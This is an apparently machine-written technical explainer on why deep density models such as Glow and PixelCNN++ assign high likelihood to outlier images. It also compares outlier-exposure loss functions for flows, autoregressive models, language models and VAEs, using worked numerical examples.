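# Training density and energy models with auxiliary outlier data

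## Why density models can prefer unfamiliar data

A density model assigns a probability density to every possible input. Researchers fit these models, now mostly neural networks, to examples from one source, then use the density of a new input to measure how well it matches that source. In 1994, Christopher Bishop discussed using this measure to detect outliers, by withholding a classifier's prediction whenever the input's density is too low. This often fails for images because the model can assign higher density to unfamiliar kinds of pictures than to the kind it was trained on. One remedy is to also train the model to assign lower density to a second dataset of stand-in outliers. How well this remedy can be expected to work depends on why the model ranks the images wrongly, which is partly due to what a density is and partly to how image models compute it.

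In-distribution data come from the source the model should describe, and an outlier is an input from any other source.

### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A density $p(x)$ is a non-negative function that integrates to one over all inputs. Its value at a point is not a probability and can exceed one; only integrating it over a region gives a probability. The log-likelihood of an input is $\log p(x)$, and maximum-likelihood training picks the parameters that maximize the total log-likelihood of the training data. Because the integral stays at one, raising the density in one place means lowering it somewhere else, which is the reason to expect low density at outliers.

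Pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, and a continuous density could grow without limit at those values, so the usual practice adds uniform noise to each pixel. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, linked the resulting log-likelihood to that of a discrete model on the original pixels. The negative of the discrete log-likelihood is the average number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would need. Dividing by the number $D$ of colour values in the image gives bits per dimension:

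$$\mathrm{bpd}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

For a 32 × 32 colour image, $D$ is 3072. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) interpret the result as the number of bits needed to encode each colour value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and an uncompressed colour value takes eight bits.

### How the models compute a likelihood, or avoid it

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN or its successor PixelCNN++, puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities, so $\log p(x) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

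A normalizing flow learns an invertible map $f$ from images to a latent space of the same dimension, where the density $p_z$ is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is the Gaussian density at the point where $f$ sends it, corrected for how much $f$ stretches space nearby:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

The second term is the volume term. Flows such as RealNVP and Glow consist of many layers whose volume terms are cheap to compute.

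An energy-based model does not require the density to be computable. A network gives each input an energy $E(x)$, and the density is $p(x) = e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, explain that almost any network can serve as the energy, but training is hard because $Z$ is unknown. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) describes autoregressive models and flows as energy-based models whose constant is always 1. Maximum-likelihood training avoids computing $Z$ by lowering the energy of data and raising the energy of samples from the model itself, a procedure described in the appendix of *Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Drawing those samples takes long chains of small random steps, and Senetaire, Jeha and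 colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, still gave the amount of computation as a reason to look for another objective. Outlier detection does not require $Z$, because it is the same for every input and ranking inputs by energy is therefore equivalent to ranking them by density.

### Turning the likelihood into a detector

The simplest detector flags every input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe the usual practice of setting this threshold on held-out in-distribution data, for instance so that the detector wrongly flags no more than a chosen share of it.

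Researchers mostly report AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, so guessing scores 50%. The other main measure, FPR95, is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

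Suppose the outlier score is bits per dimension, and five in-distribution images score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, while three outliers score 3.5, 3.7 and 4.0. The outlier scores higher in twelve of the fifteen possible pairs, so AUROC is 80%. With only three outliers, detecting 95% means detecting all of them, so the threshold is 3.5. Two of the five in-distribution images score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. If a fourth outlier, a very smooth picture, scores 2.5, it scores lower than all five in-distribution images, and AUROC drops to 12 out of 20, or 60%. FPR95 rises to 100%, because a threshold low enough to detect the smooth picture also flags every in-distribution image.

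### The likelihood failure

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (October 2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that whole datasets behave like that fourth outlier. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and the like, and measured the likelihood of photographed house numbers from SVHN. They also trained it on FashionMNIST, which contains grey images of clothing, and measured the likelihood of grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST.

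| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model needs 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN images, which show house numbers, than for CIFAR-10 images. Over 3072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the geometric mean density is higher for SVHN images by a factor of roughly $2^{3300}$. Histograms showed the whole SVHN set shifted towards high likelihood, so the higher average isn't due to a few unusual images.

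Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect when they trained Glow on celebrity faces (CelebA) or ImageNet, and when they replaced Glow with PixelCNN or a variational autoencoder, a latent-variable model that gives only a bound on the likelihood. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model assigned its highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

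The gap in likelihood persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. The volume term was the part of the formula that favoured SVHN, but it does not fully explain the gap, because a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image still assigned SVHN higher likelihoods.

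Likelihood does far worse than guessing at detecting SVHN images as outliers when the model is trained on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 15.8% and an FPR95 of 98.8% for PixelCNN++, and Kirichenko and colleagues got AUROCs of 5.5% for Glow and 6.0% for RealNVP. Reversing the detector's decisions would not help, because other outliers do tend to get lower likelihoods than the training data. The same PixelCNN++ reached an AUROC of 76.4% on scene photographs from the LSUN dataset and 100% on Gaussian noise. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same problem for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA.

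### Why a good fit does not rule it out

Outliers can receive high density even though the total probability is one, because in 3072 dimensions a region of very high density can be so small that it holds almost no probability. A standard Gaussian of that dimension has its highest density at the centre, but its samples land about 55 units away, where the log density is lower by 0.72 bits per dimension. An outlier at the exact centre would therefore have higher density than practically every genuine sample, even when the density is correct.

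Kirichenko and colleagues showed that any bounded density can be modified to give a finite set of outliers arbitrarily high density without changing its values on a finite training set. The modification leaves the density unchanged inside tiny balls around the training points, which hold very little probability, and moves the rest of the mass into tiny balls around the outliers. The training objective alone therefore does not determine which inputs a model treats as unfamiliar. That depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning which of the many equally good solutions its architecture and training procedure tend to produce.

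Even a perfect fit leaves room for the failure. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let $P$ be the in-distribution source, $Q$ the source of the outliers and $p_\theta$ the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q \| p_\theta) - D_{KL}(P \| p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P),$$

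where $H$ is entropy, roughly how varied and unpredictable the data are, and $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the model fits a source. A good detector needs the left side to be positive. A well-fitted model makes $D_{KL}(P\|p_\theta)$ small, and $D_{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)$ is positive and helps. But if the outliers have much lower entropy than the familiar data, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is a large negative number and can outweigh the rest.

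Kim and Yoon checked this by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy without changing their subject, house numbers. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, AUROC rose from its usual low value to nearly 100% once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01.

Nalisnick and colleagues had reached a related conclusion by analysing pixel variances. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the average image and found that, for Glow with a constant volume term, the dataset with the smaller pixel variance should have the higher likelihood whatever the parameters. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixels, but SVHN varies less in all three colour channels, so they described it as one that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood as predicted. They called the expansion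 crude, and it holds only near the average image. It also leaves out the relation between neighbouring pixels, which later work found to explain most of the effect.

### Low-level features dominate the likelihood

The leading explanation is that an image's likelihood depends mostly on local texture that all natural images share, and hardly at all on what the image shows. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found evidence for this in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), the similar CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and 80 Million Tiny Images (a very broad collection of small pictures from the web), and compared how the models ranked images by likelihood. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.96 for every pair of models,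 so the models ranked images in nearly the same order despite their different training data.

Much cruder scores also recover that order. The same group computed each pixel's difference from the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, looked up how frequent that difference is, and summed the logarithms of these frequencies over the image. This score contains no information about objects, yet on SVHN and CIFAR-10 images it correlated above 0.83 with the likelihoods from full Glow models. A small Glow that treated each 8 × 8 patch as a separate image reached correlations above 0.95.

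Another experiment separated texture from content. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each spatial frequency, and phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases.

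The training set does have some effect on the likelihoods. Glow trained on Tiny Images needs 2.34 bits per dimension for SVHN, and Glow trained on SVHN itself needs 2.07. On CIFAR-10, however, the Tiny Images model needs 3.41 bits, against 3.40 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Training on CIFAR-10 specifically saves only a hundredth of a bit, while the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 images is more than a hundred times as large. Any information in the likelihood about which dataset an image belongs to is therefore small compared with the part that all the models share. Glow processes an image at three successive scales, and the models differ at the last, coarsest one, whose contributions to the likelihood correlate at only 0.26 on average between models, against 0.99 for the whole likelihood.

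A comparison in the same paper suggests that architecture causes much of this. Convolutional networks work on small neighbourhoods of pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers and trained the model on FashionMNIST. It fit the data much worse than the convolutional model (4.8 bits per dimension versus 2.9) but was far better at detecting MNIST digits as outliers (81% AUROC versus 15%).

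### How coupling layers produce the effect

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside RealNVP and Glow to find out how a flow can raise the likelihood of pictures unlike any in its training data. These flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and transforms the other, "masked" part $x_{\text{change}}$ using a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ that a network computes from $x_{\text{id}}$:

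$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

The layer's volume term is the sum of the values of $s$, so training favours large scales. But large scales also move the output far from the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is tiny, unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is already close to zero. The layer can therefore combine large scales with a high-density output only if $-t$ accurately predicts the masked pixels.

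When a single layer feeds the Gaussian directly and its network predicts 0.49 for a masked pixel with value 0.50, a scale factor of 100 turns the error of 0.01 into 1. This adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the volume term and subtracts 0.5 from the Gaussian term. If the error is 0.2, the same factor turns it into 20 and subtracts 200 from the Gaussian term. Each time the typical error halves, the scale can double, which adds one bit to the pixel's log-likelihood. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict from one another.

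In the standard design the mask is a checkerboard, so each masked pixel is surrounded by visible ones and is easy to predict from them in almost any picture with smooth areas. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and plotted what its layers computed for an MNIST digit. The networks predicted the digit's masked pixels well, just as they did for clothing, and the scales were largest on plain background and large patches of one colour. SVHN pictures have more such patches than CIFAR-10 pictures.

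The researchers found a second way that the network can predict hidden pixels when they removed neighbouring pixels by masking the whole top or bottom half of the image. The first layer predicted its half poorly, but the second and third layers produced almost perfect reconstructions, even of MNIST digits. A network trained only on clothing could not work out half of a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then decoded. The researchers call this coupling-layer co-adaptation. They suspect that it also occurs under checkerboard masks but have not shown this.

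Most of this evidence is pictures of layer activations, not measured effects. Architectural changes that obstruct the two routes improved the ranking of in-distribution data, though not always enough to rank it first, which gives some support to a causal reading. The account covers only flows with coupling layers. A similar explanation seems plausible for autoregressive models, whose log-likelihood is explicitly a sum of next-pixel log-probabilities.

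### A preference for simple images

Networks other than flows also assign higher density to simple images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network and compared the rankings with each image's JPEG file size, which is smaller for simpler images. Images with smaller files consistently had higher density. The Spearman correlation between density and JPEG simplicity was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. It was 0.58 for I-JEPA, which learns image features and has no likelihood of its own, so Lu and colleagues estimated density from the network's derivatives.

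Lu and colleagues then retrained iGPT and Glow on a single image, the training image that the original models rated least likely. On the full test set, the new rankings still correlated with the original ones at 0.94 or more for iGPT and 0.84 or more for Glow. An abundance of simple images in the training data cannot explain this agreement. The feature learner DINOv2 was an exception, with near-zero correlations with most of the other models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between small CIFAR-10 images and the high-resolution images DINOv2 was trained on. They offer no final theory of why the other models rate simpler images as more likely.

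Simplicity does not explain every case. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved and notes that complexity offers no explanation when familiar data and outliers are equally complex. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are such a pair, and the PixelCNN++ of Hendrycks and colleagues had an AUROC of 52.4% on them, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The same model scored 44.2% on Rademacher noise, which is not simple, since every value is randomly one of two extremes.

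It is also unclear whether the likelihood failure is a fault. Nalisnick and colleagues declined to conclude that they had found a pathology. According to the entropy argument, even a perfect density model could assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data, in which case any training that removes this behavior moves the model away from the true density. According to the inductive-bias argument, many densities fit the training data equally well, and image models happen to learn one that assigns high likelihood to every smooth image, so a model could learn a better one.

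### Outlier exposure

In December 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure, based on the idea that more data might show where density should be low if the in-distribution data do not. They keep the ordinary training loss and add a second, weighted loss on an auxiliary set of stand-in outliers. For a density model, the second loss pushes the likelihood of these outliers below that of the in-distribution data. When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, they took the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing images that also occur in the CIFAR datasets. They test on outliers from different datasets because the kinds of outliers that will appear in deployment are not known in advance.

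A flow can respond to such a loss. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and it separated the two cleanly. The effect on inputs from neither dataset is harder to predict. Their proposition still applies when the auxiliary outliers are included. Any finite collection of images determines the density only at those images, and elsewhere the density depends on how the architecture generalises. A penalty on one collection of outliers may therefore not lower the likelihood of kinds that are absent from it.

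The other question is whether training with the penalty repairs the density itself. The likelihood might come to depend on the objects in a picture. Or the model might learn something like a classifier for the auxiliary outliers, while its density still favours smooth images wherever that classifier does not respond. Lu and colleagues suspect that several related remedies, such as likelihood ratios and corrections for compressibility, similarly leave the underlying problem in place and work by partly cancelling the ranking by simplicity. When they applied a JPEG-based correction to Glow, the corrected scores still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity.

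## Loss functions for models with a computable likelihood

Autoregressive models and flows give the exact log-likelihood of any input, so researchers can write a penalty on auxiliary outliers directly in terms of it. Let $\mathrm{nll}(x)$ stand for the negative log-likelihood $-\log p(x)$, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). By the chain rule, the penalty on an auxiliary outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ contributes

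$$w \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{\text{out}})$$

to the gradient with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, where $w$ is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $\log p_\theta(x_{\text{out}})$. Ordinary training gives every in-distribution image a weight of 1. If $w = 3$, taking one nat away from an outlier lowers the total loss three times as much as adding one nat to an in-distribution image.

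The losses for images differ mostly in how $w$ changes as the outlier becomes less likely. If $w$ never reaches zero, training can lower the total loss forever by making outliers less likely, at the expense of the fit to the in-distribution data. If $w$ reaches zero too early, outliers keep a high likelihood.

Bounding $w$ does not bound the gradient, because the other factor can grow. The log-likelihood of a flow with a Gaussian latent space contains the term $-\|f(x)\|^2/2$. Moving an outlier's latent point from 1,000 to 2,000 units from the centre lowers this term by 1.5 million nats, while the whole log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is several thousand nats. An outlier that is far out can therefore dominate a training step unless its $w$ is close to zero.

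### A margin between two images

Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with a margin loss. For one in-distribution image and one outlier, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\ \text{num\_pixels} + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}.$$

The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds that of the in-distribution image by num_pixels. Until then, $w$ is 1 times the penalty's weight in the total loss, and the in-distribution image gets an equally strong push towards higher likelihood. Both pushes stop abruptly at the margin, where lowering the outlier's likelihood further does not reduce the loss.

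If an in-distribution image has 3.0 bits per dimension and a smooth outlier has 2.1, their negative log-likelihoods over 3,072 dimensions are about 6,388 and 4,472 nats. With num_pixels equal to 1,024, the loss is $1{,}024 + 6{,}388 - 4{,}472 = 2{,}940$ nats. If the in-distribution value stays fixed, the loss reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood rises to 7,412 nats, or about 3.48 bits per dimension, which lowers its density by a factor of roughly $2^{4240}$.

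The value of num_pixels may not be 1,024, because a 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 colour values. If the formula counts colour values, the loss in the example is 4,988 nats and the outlier must reach 4.44 bits per dimension. The unit is also unclear, since Hendrycks and colleagues call $\mathrm{nll}/\text{num\_pixels}$ "bits per pixel". If the nll is in bits, a margin of 1,024 is only a third of a bit per dimension. The *outlier exposure* code released by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) does not seem to settle this, because its readme lists the language, multiclass and calibration experiments but no PixelCNN++ code. Whatever num_pixels counts, dividing the loss by it shows that the margin is exactly one unit of the outlier score.

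A weakness of this loss is that it compares the likelihoods of two different images, which depend heavily on how smooth each image is. When the same outlier at 2.1 bits is paired with a busy in-distribution image at 4.5 bits, the loss is about 6,130 nats. When it is paired with a smooth one at 1.5 bits, the loss is zero, even though the outlier is just as foreign to the dataset. The loss is zero for every pair only if the model makes each auxiliary outlier less likely than the busiest in-distribution image by the full margin.

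Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs (passes through the training data), which was enough for the training loss to converge. Schirrmeister and colleagues also tried a margin loss and found that detection could drop late in training. This may be because the penalty stops abruptly when a pair clears the margin. Once nearly all pairs have cleared it, only the ordinary likelihood term is left, and that term caused the original likelihood failure. The penalty resumes if auxiliary outliers drift back inside the margin, but other kinds of outlier could drift back without triggering it.

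### Uniform predictions for text

For language models, Hendrycks and colleagues used a loss that involves no comparison with in-distribution data. A language model predicts a probability for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, given the text so far. At each position of an outlier sequence, the penalty is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to this prediction:

$$-\frac{1}{V} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

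The loss reaches its minimum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally probable. It has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a predicted probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. However, the derivative with respect to the score that the network gives token $v$ before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) is $p(v \mid x_{<t}) - 1/V$. This always lies between $-1/V$ and 1, and it is zero for all tokens only when the prediction is uniform.

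With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction assigns 13.3 bits to every possible next word. If the model gave the actual next word of an outlier sentence a probability below one in 10,000, the penalty would raise that probability. The loss therefore moves the likelihood of outlier text to a fixed, low value, and going lower does not reduce the loss further. For images, the same target would be eight bits per colour value, far above the 3.48 bits at which the margin loss reaches zero in the example.

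Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, for 300 epochs at the word level and 50 at the character level. They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs with WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the auxiliary outliers. The models read separate sequences of 70 words or 150 characters. They did not carry the network's internal state over from one sequence to the next, because that would have made outliers much easier to detect.

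The model can learn a shortcut. If only the outlier text contained capital letters, a character-level model could learn to predict uniformly after a capital letter and normally everywhere else. This would lower the loss without teaching the model anything about other outliers. For the character-level model, Hendrycks and colleagues therefore converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed the characters that do not occur in the Penn Treebank. They report that making the auxiliary text more similar to the in-distribution text significantly improved detection in their language experiments. Another difficulty is that many short stretches of text could come from either source. For these, the two loss terms conflict, and the prediction ends up between the real word frequencies and the uniform distribution.

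### A reference model for every outlier

Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) compared the likelihoods of one outlier under two models. They first trained a general model $p_g$ on a broad collection of images and froze it. The in-distribution model $p_{\text{in}}$ then gets the usual likelihood term, plus a penalty on images from the broad collection:

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_g(x) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

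When the temperature $T$ is 1, the sigmoid $\sigma$ equals $p_g/(p_g + p_{\text{in}})$, which is the probability that the image came from the broad collection if both densities are correct and both sources are equally common. The penalty is then the ordinary loss of a two-class classifier that should assign every auxiliary image to the broad collection.

An image's smoothness matters much less here than in the margin loss because both likelihoods are for the same image. A smooth outlier has a high likelihood under both models, so most of the effect of smoothness cancels in the difference.

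Differentiating the penalty gives

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{T}\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_g(x)}{T}\right).$$

Schirrmeister and colleagues set $T = 1000$ and $\lambda = 6000$, so $w$ lies between 0 and 6 and equals 3 when both models assign the outlier the same likelihood. As the in-distribution model assigns the outlier a lower likelihood, $w$ falls smoothly but never reaches zero. When $\log p_{\text{in}}$ is 5,000 nats below $\log p_g$, $w$ is about 0.04.

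These large values suit the size of the log-likelihoods. In 3,072 dimensions, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension between two models is 213 nats. With $T = 1$, the sigmoid would be practically 0 or 1 for almost every image, and $w$ would jump from $\lambda$ to 0 where the two models agree. A temperature of 1000 spreads this change over several thousand nats. The large $\lambda$ makes up for the division by $T$.

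Suppose the general model assigns the outlier from the earlier example 2.2 bits per dimension and the in-distribution model assigns it 2.1. Then $w$ is 3.3. When training has raised the in-distribution model's value to 3.48 bits, where the margin loss reaches zero, $w$ is still 0.37.

The readme of *hierarchical anomaly detection*, the code for these experiments, describes training a Tiny Images model first and then fine-tuning the saved model on other datasets. If the in-distribution model starts as a copy of the general model, both give each image the same likelihood, so every outlier starts with a weight of 3, where the sigmoid is steepest.

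Training with outliers also produced log-likelihoods of negative infinity, and Schirrmeister and colleagues skipped the minibatches (the small groups of images that make up one training step) in which this happened. In exact arithmetic, the logistic penalty is harmless in this case because the sigmoid is 1, the loss is 0 and $w$ is 0. But a computer that multiplies this zero by an infinite derivative gets an undefined value, which can spread to all parameters in a single update. Skipping the minibatch avoids this and loses little training signal, since the outlier's likelihood doesn't need to be lowered further. However, the in-distribution images in the same minibatch are skipped too.

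### Signed likelihood with a limit

The simplest way to use the outliers is to subtract their nll from the training loss. Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p_\theta(y)],$$

where $p$ is the in-distribution source and $q$ the auxiliary one. Every outlier has $w = 1$ however unlikely it already is, and the loss has no lower limit: as an outlier's density approaches zero, its nll goes to infinity and the total loss to minus infinity.

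Schmier and colleagues therefore clamp the second term. If an outlier's log density falls below a chosen limit $\epsilon$, they replace it with $\epsilon$, which makes the gradient for that outlier zero. This loss has one fixed limit for all outliers, whereas the margin loss uses a different in-distribution image as the reference for each pair.

They set $\epsilon = 0$ in most experiments. The effect of this choice depends on the units of the data, because changing the units of a continuous quantity changes its density. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the uniform distribution has a log density of zero, which corresponds to eight bits per dimension. An ordinary image at 3.0 bits per dimension then has a log density of about +10,650 nats, so the penalty can lower the density of outliers a long way before they reach $\epsilon$. If neighbouring pixel values are one unit apart, the same image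 has a log density of −6,388 nats. Almost every image is then below $\epsilon$ from the start, so the penalty almost never applies.

Schmier and colleagues saw the same effect in a one-dimensional test. Their in-distribution data came from a standard Gaussian, whose log density is at most −0.92. With a limit of 0, the flow ignored the outliers and learned the ordinary in-distribution density. With a limit far below the in-distribution log densities, the flow fit high densities less well because it also had to represent very thin tails. For a new dataset, they recommend training an ordinary flow first and choosing the limit from its log densities on in-distribution data, for example using the 10% quantile.

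Within a reasonable range, the exact limit mattered little. With CIFAR-10's cat images as in-distribution data and the other nine classes as outliers, AUROC stayed within 0.4 points of 92.8% for all four limits tested. At each limit, easy outliers passed it and hard ones overlapped with the cats.

Most of these experiments train the flow on image features instead of pixels. The features are 128 numbers per image from MoCo, a network that others had already trained on ImageNet without labels. Schmier and colleagues also trained Glow directly on images, but found this less stable than training on features. Sampling from these Glow models produced undefined numbers, a problem they did not solve. They suggest that the training may need more tuning or a better architecture. Training on features was also faster, at 15.5 milliseconds per step for one ImageNet image with MoCo, compared with 338 with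 Glow.

They stopped training early based on how well the flow separated held-out in-distribution images from held-out ImageNet images. Because ImageNet was also their auxiliary outlier set, this criterion guards against overfitting to individual images but not to ImageNet as a kind of outlier.

*Self-Supervised Normalizing Flows for Image Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Chiu and Lai, 2023) trains a flow to assign low likelihood to synthetic anomalies. The loss includes constraints on the anomalous images so that training focuses on the normal ones.

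The table shows how $w$ changes in the worked example as training lowers the outlier's likelihood. The in-distribution image stays at 3.0 bits per dimension, and the general model's value for the outlier stays at 2.2. The margin loss has a weight of 1 and a margin of 1,024 nats, and the signed loss has its limit at eight bits.

| Outlier, bits per dimension | $w$, margin loss | $w$, logistic loss | $w$, signed loss |
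|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 3.32 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 8.1 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 |

The logistic loss has its largest gradient at the start, when the outlier is more likely than the in-distribution image, and its gradient is almost zero by the time the outlier reaches 4.5 bits. The signed loss, with its limit at eight bits, still gives an outlier at 4.5 bits as much weight as an in-distribution image, although their likelihoods are already far apart. A lower limit would avoid this, but choosing one requires knowing roughly where the in-distribution log densities lie.

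### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Researchers can add the penalty from the first training step or only when fine-tuning a model after ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues chose fine-tuning because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. They compared the two only for classifiers, and training from scratch did better. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average FPR95 of 34.9% without outlier exposure, 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.2% after training from scratch. Its classification error was also lowest when trained from scratch with outliers, at 4.3%, against 5.2% without outliers and 5.3% after fine-tuning. These results are weak evidence about density models, since a classifier's penalty only makes its class predictions more uniform on outliers and does not interfere with fitting a density.

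Schmier and colleagues compared two ways of training flows on MoCo features. One used the signed loss throughout, while the other trained an ordinary flow first and then used the signed loss for two epochs. Both used ImageNet as the auxiliary outlier set.

| In-distribution data and test outliers | AUROC, signed loss throughout | AUROC, two epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-100 superclass, the other 19 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
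| Celebrity faces of one gender, the other gender | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 90.3% | 84.7% |

Fine-tuning was slightly better for single classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training with the signed loss throughout was better for the faces and for SVHN, and Schmier and colleagues note that the in-distribution data are larger and more diverse in these cases. The difference on SVHN is the largest, at 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over three runs for each version. The difference on the faces is less clear, because the results varied by 2.1 and 1.2 points. These results don't favour either schedule in general, and they come from features, on which training was stable. Training on pixels was not stable, and a short fine-tuning phase there at least leaves less time for the likelihoods of outliers to diverge.

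### Why variational autoencoders need a different penalty

All four losses require the likelihood itself or the predicted probabilities that make it up. A variational autoencoder (VAE) provides neither. It assumes that each image comes from a hidden vector $z$ with a simple prior distribution $p(z)$. A decoder network gives $p(x \mid z)$, and the likelihood $p(x)$ is the average of this over all $z$, which is too expensive to compute. An encoder network therefore proposes a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the vectors likely to have produced $x$, and training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

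$$\log p(x) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Raising a lower bound on the log-likelihood, such as the ELBO, is useful for in-distribution data because the log-likelihood can never be below it, but lowering the bound for an outlier does not guarantee that the outlier's log-likelihood falls. Suppose an outlier image has a log-likelihood of −4,000 nats and an ELBO of −4,010. If the encoder starts producing unsuitable latent vectors for this image, the ELBO may drop to −8,000 while the log-likelihood stays at −4,000. The penalty would then appear to work even though the density had not changed.

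Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, address this with an upper bound for the outliers. Their setting is one with a few labelled anomalies that do not cover all the kinds that may appear, such as some images of the digit 1 when the normal data are zeros and any other digit counts as an anomaly. They want to maximise $\log p(x_{\text{in}}) - \gamma \log p(x_{\text{out}})$, where $\gamma$ weights the penalty. For the second term they use the χ upper bound, or CUBO, which Dieng and colleagues had derived:

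$$\log p(x) \ \le\ \frac{1}{n} \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right)^{n}\right], \qquad n > 1.$$

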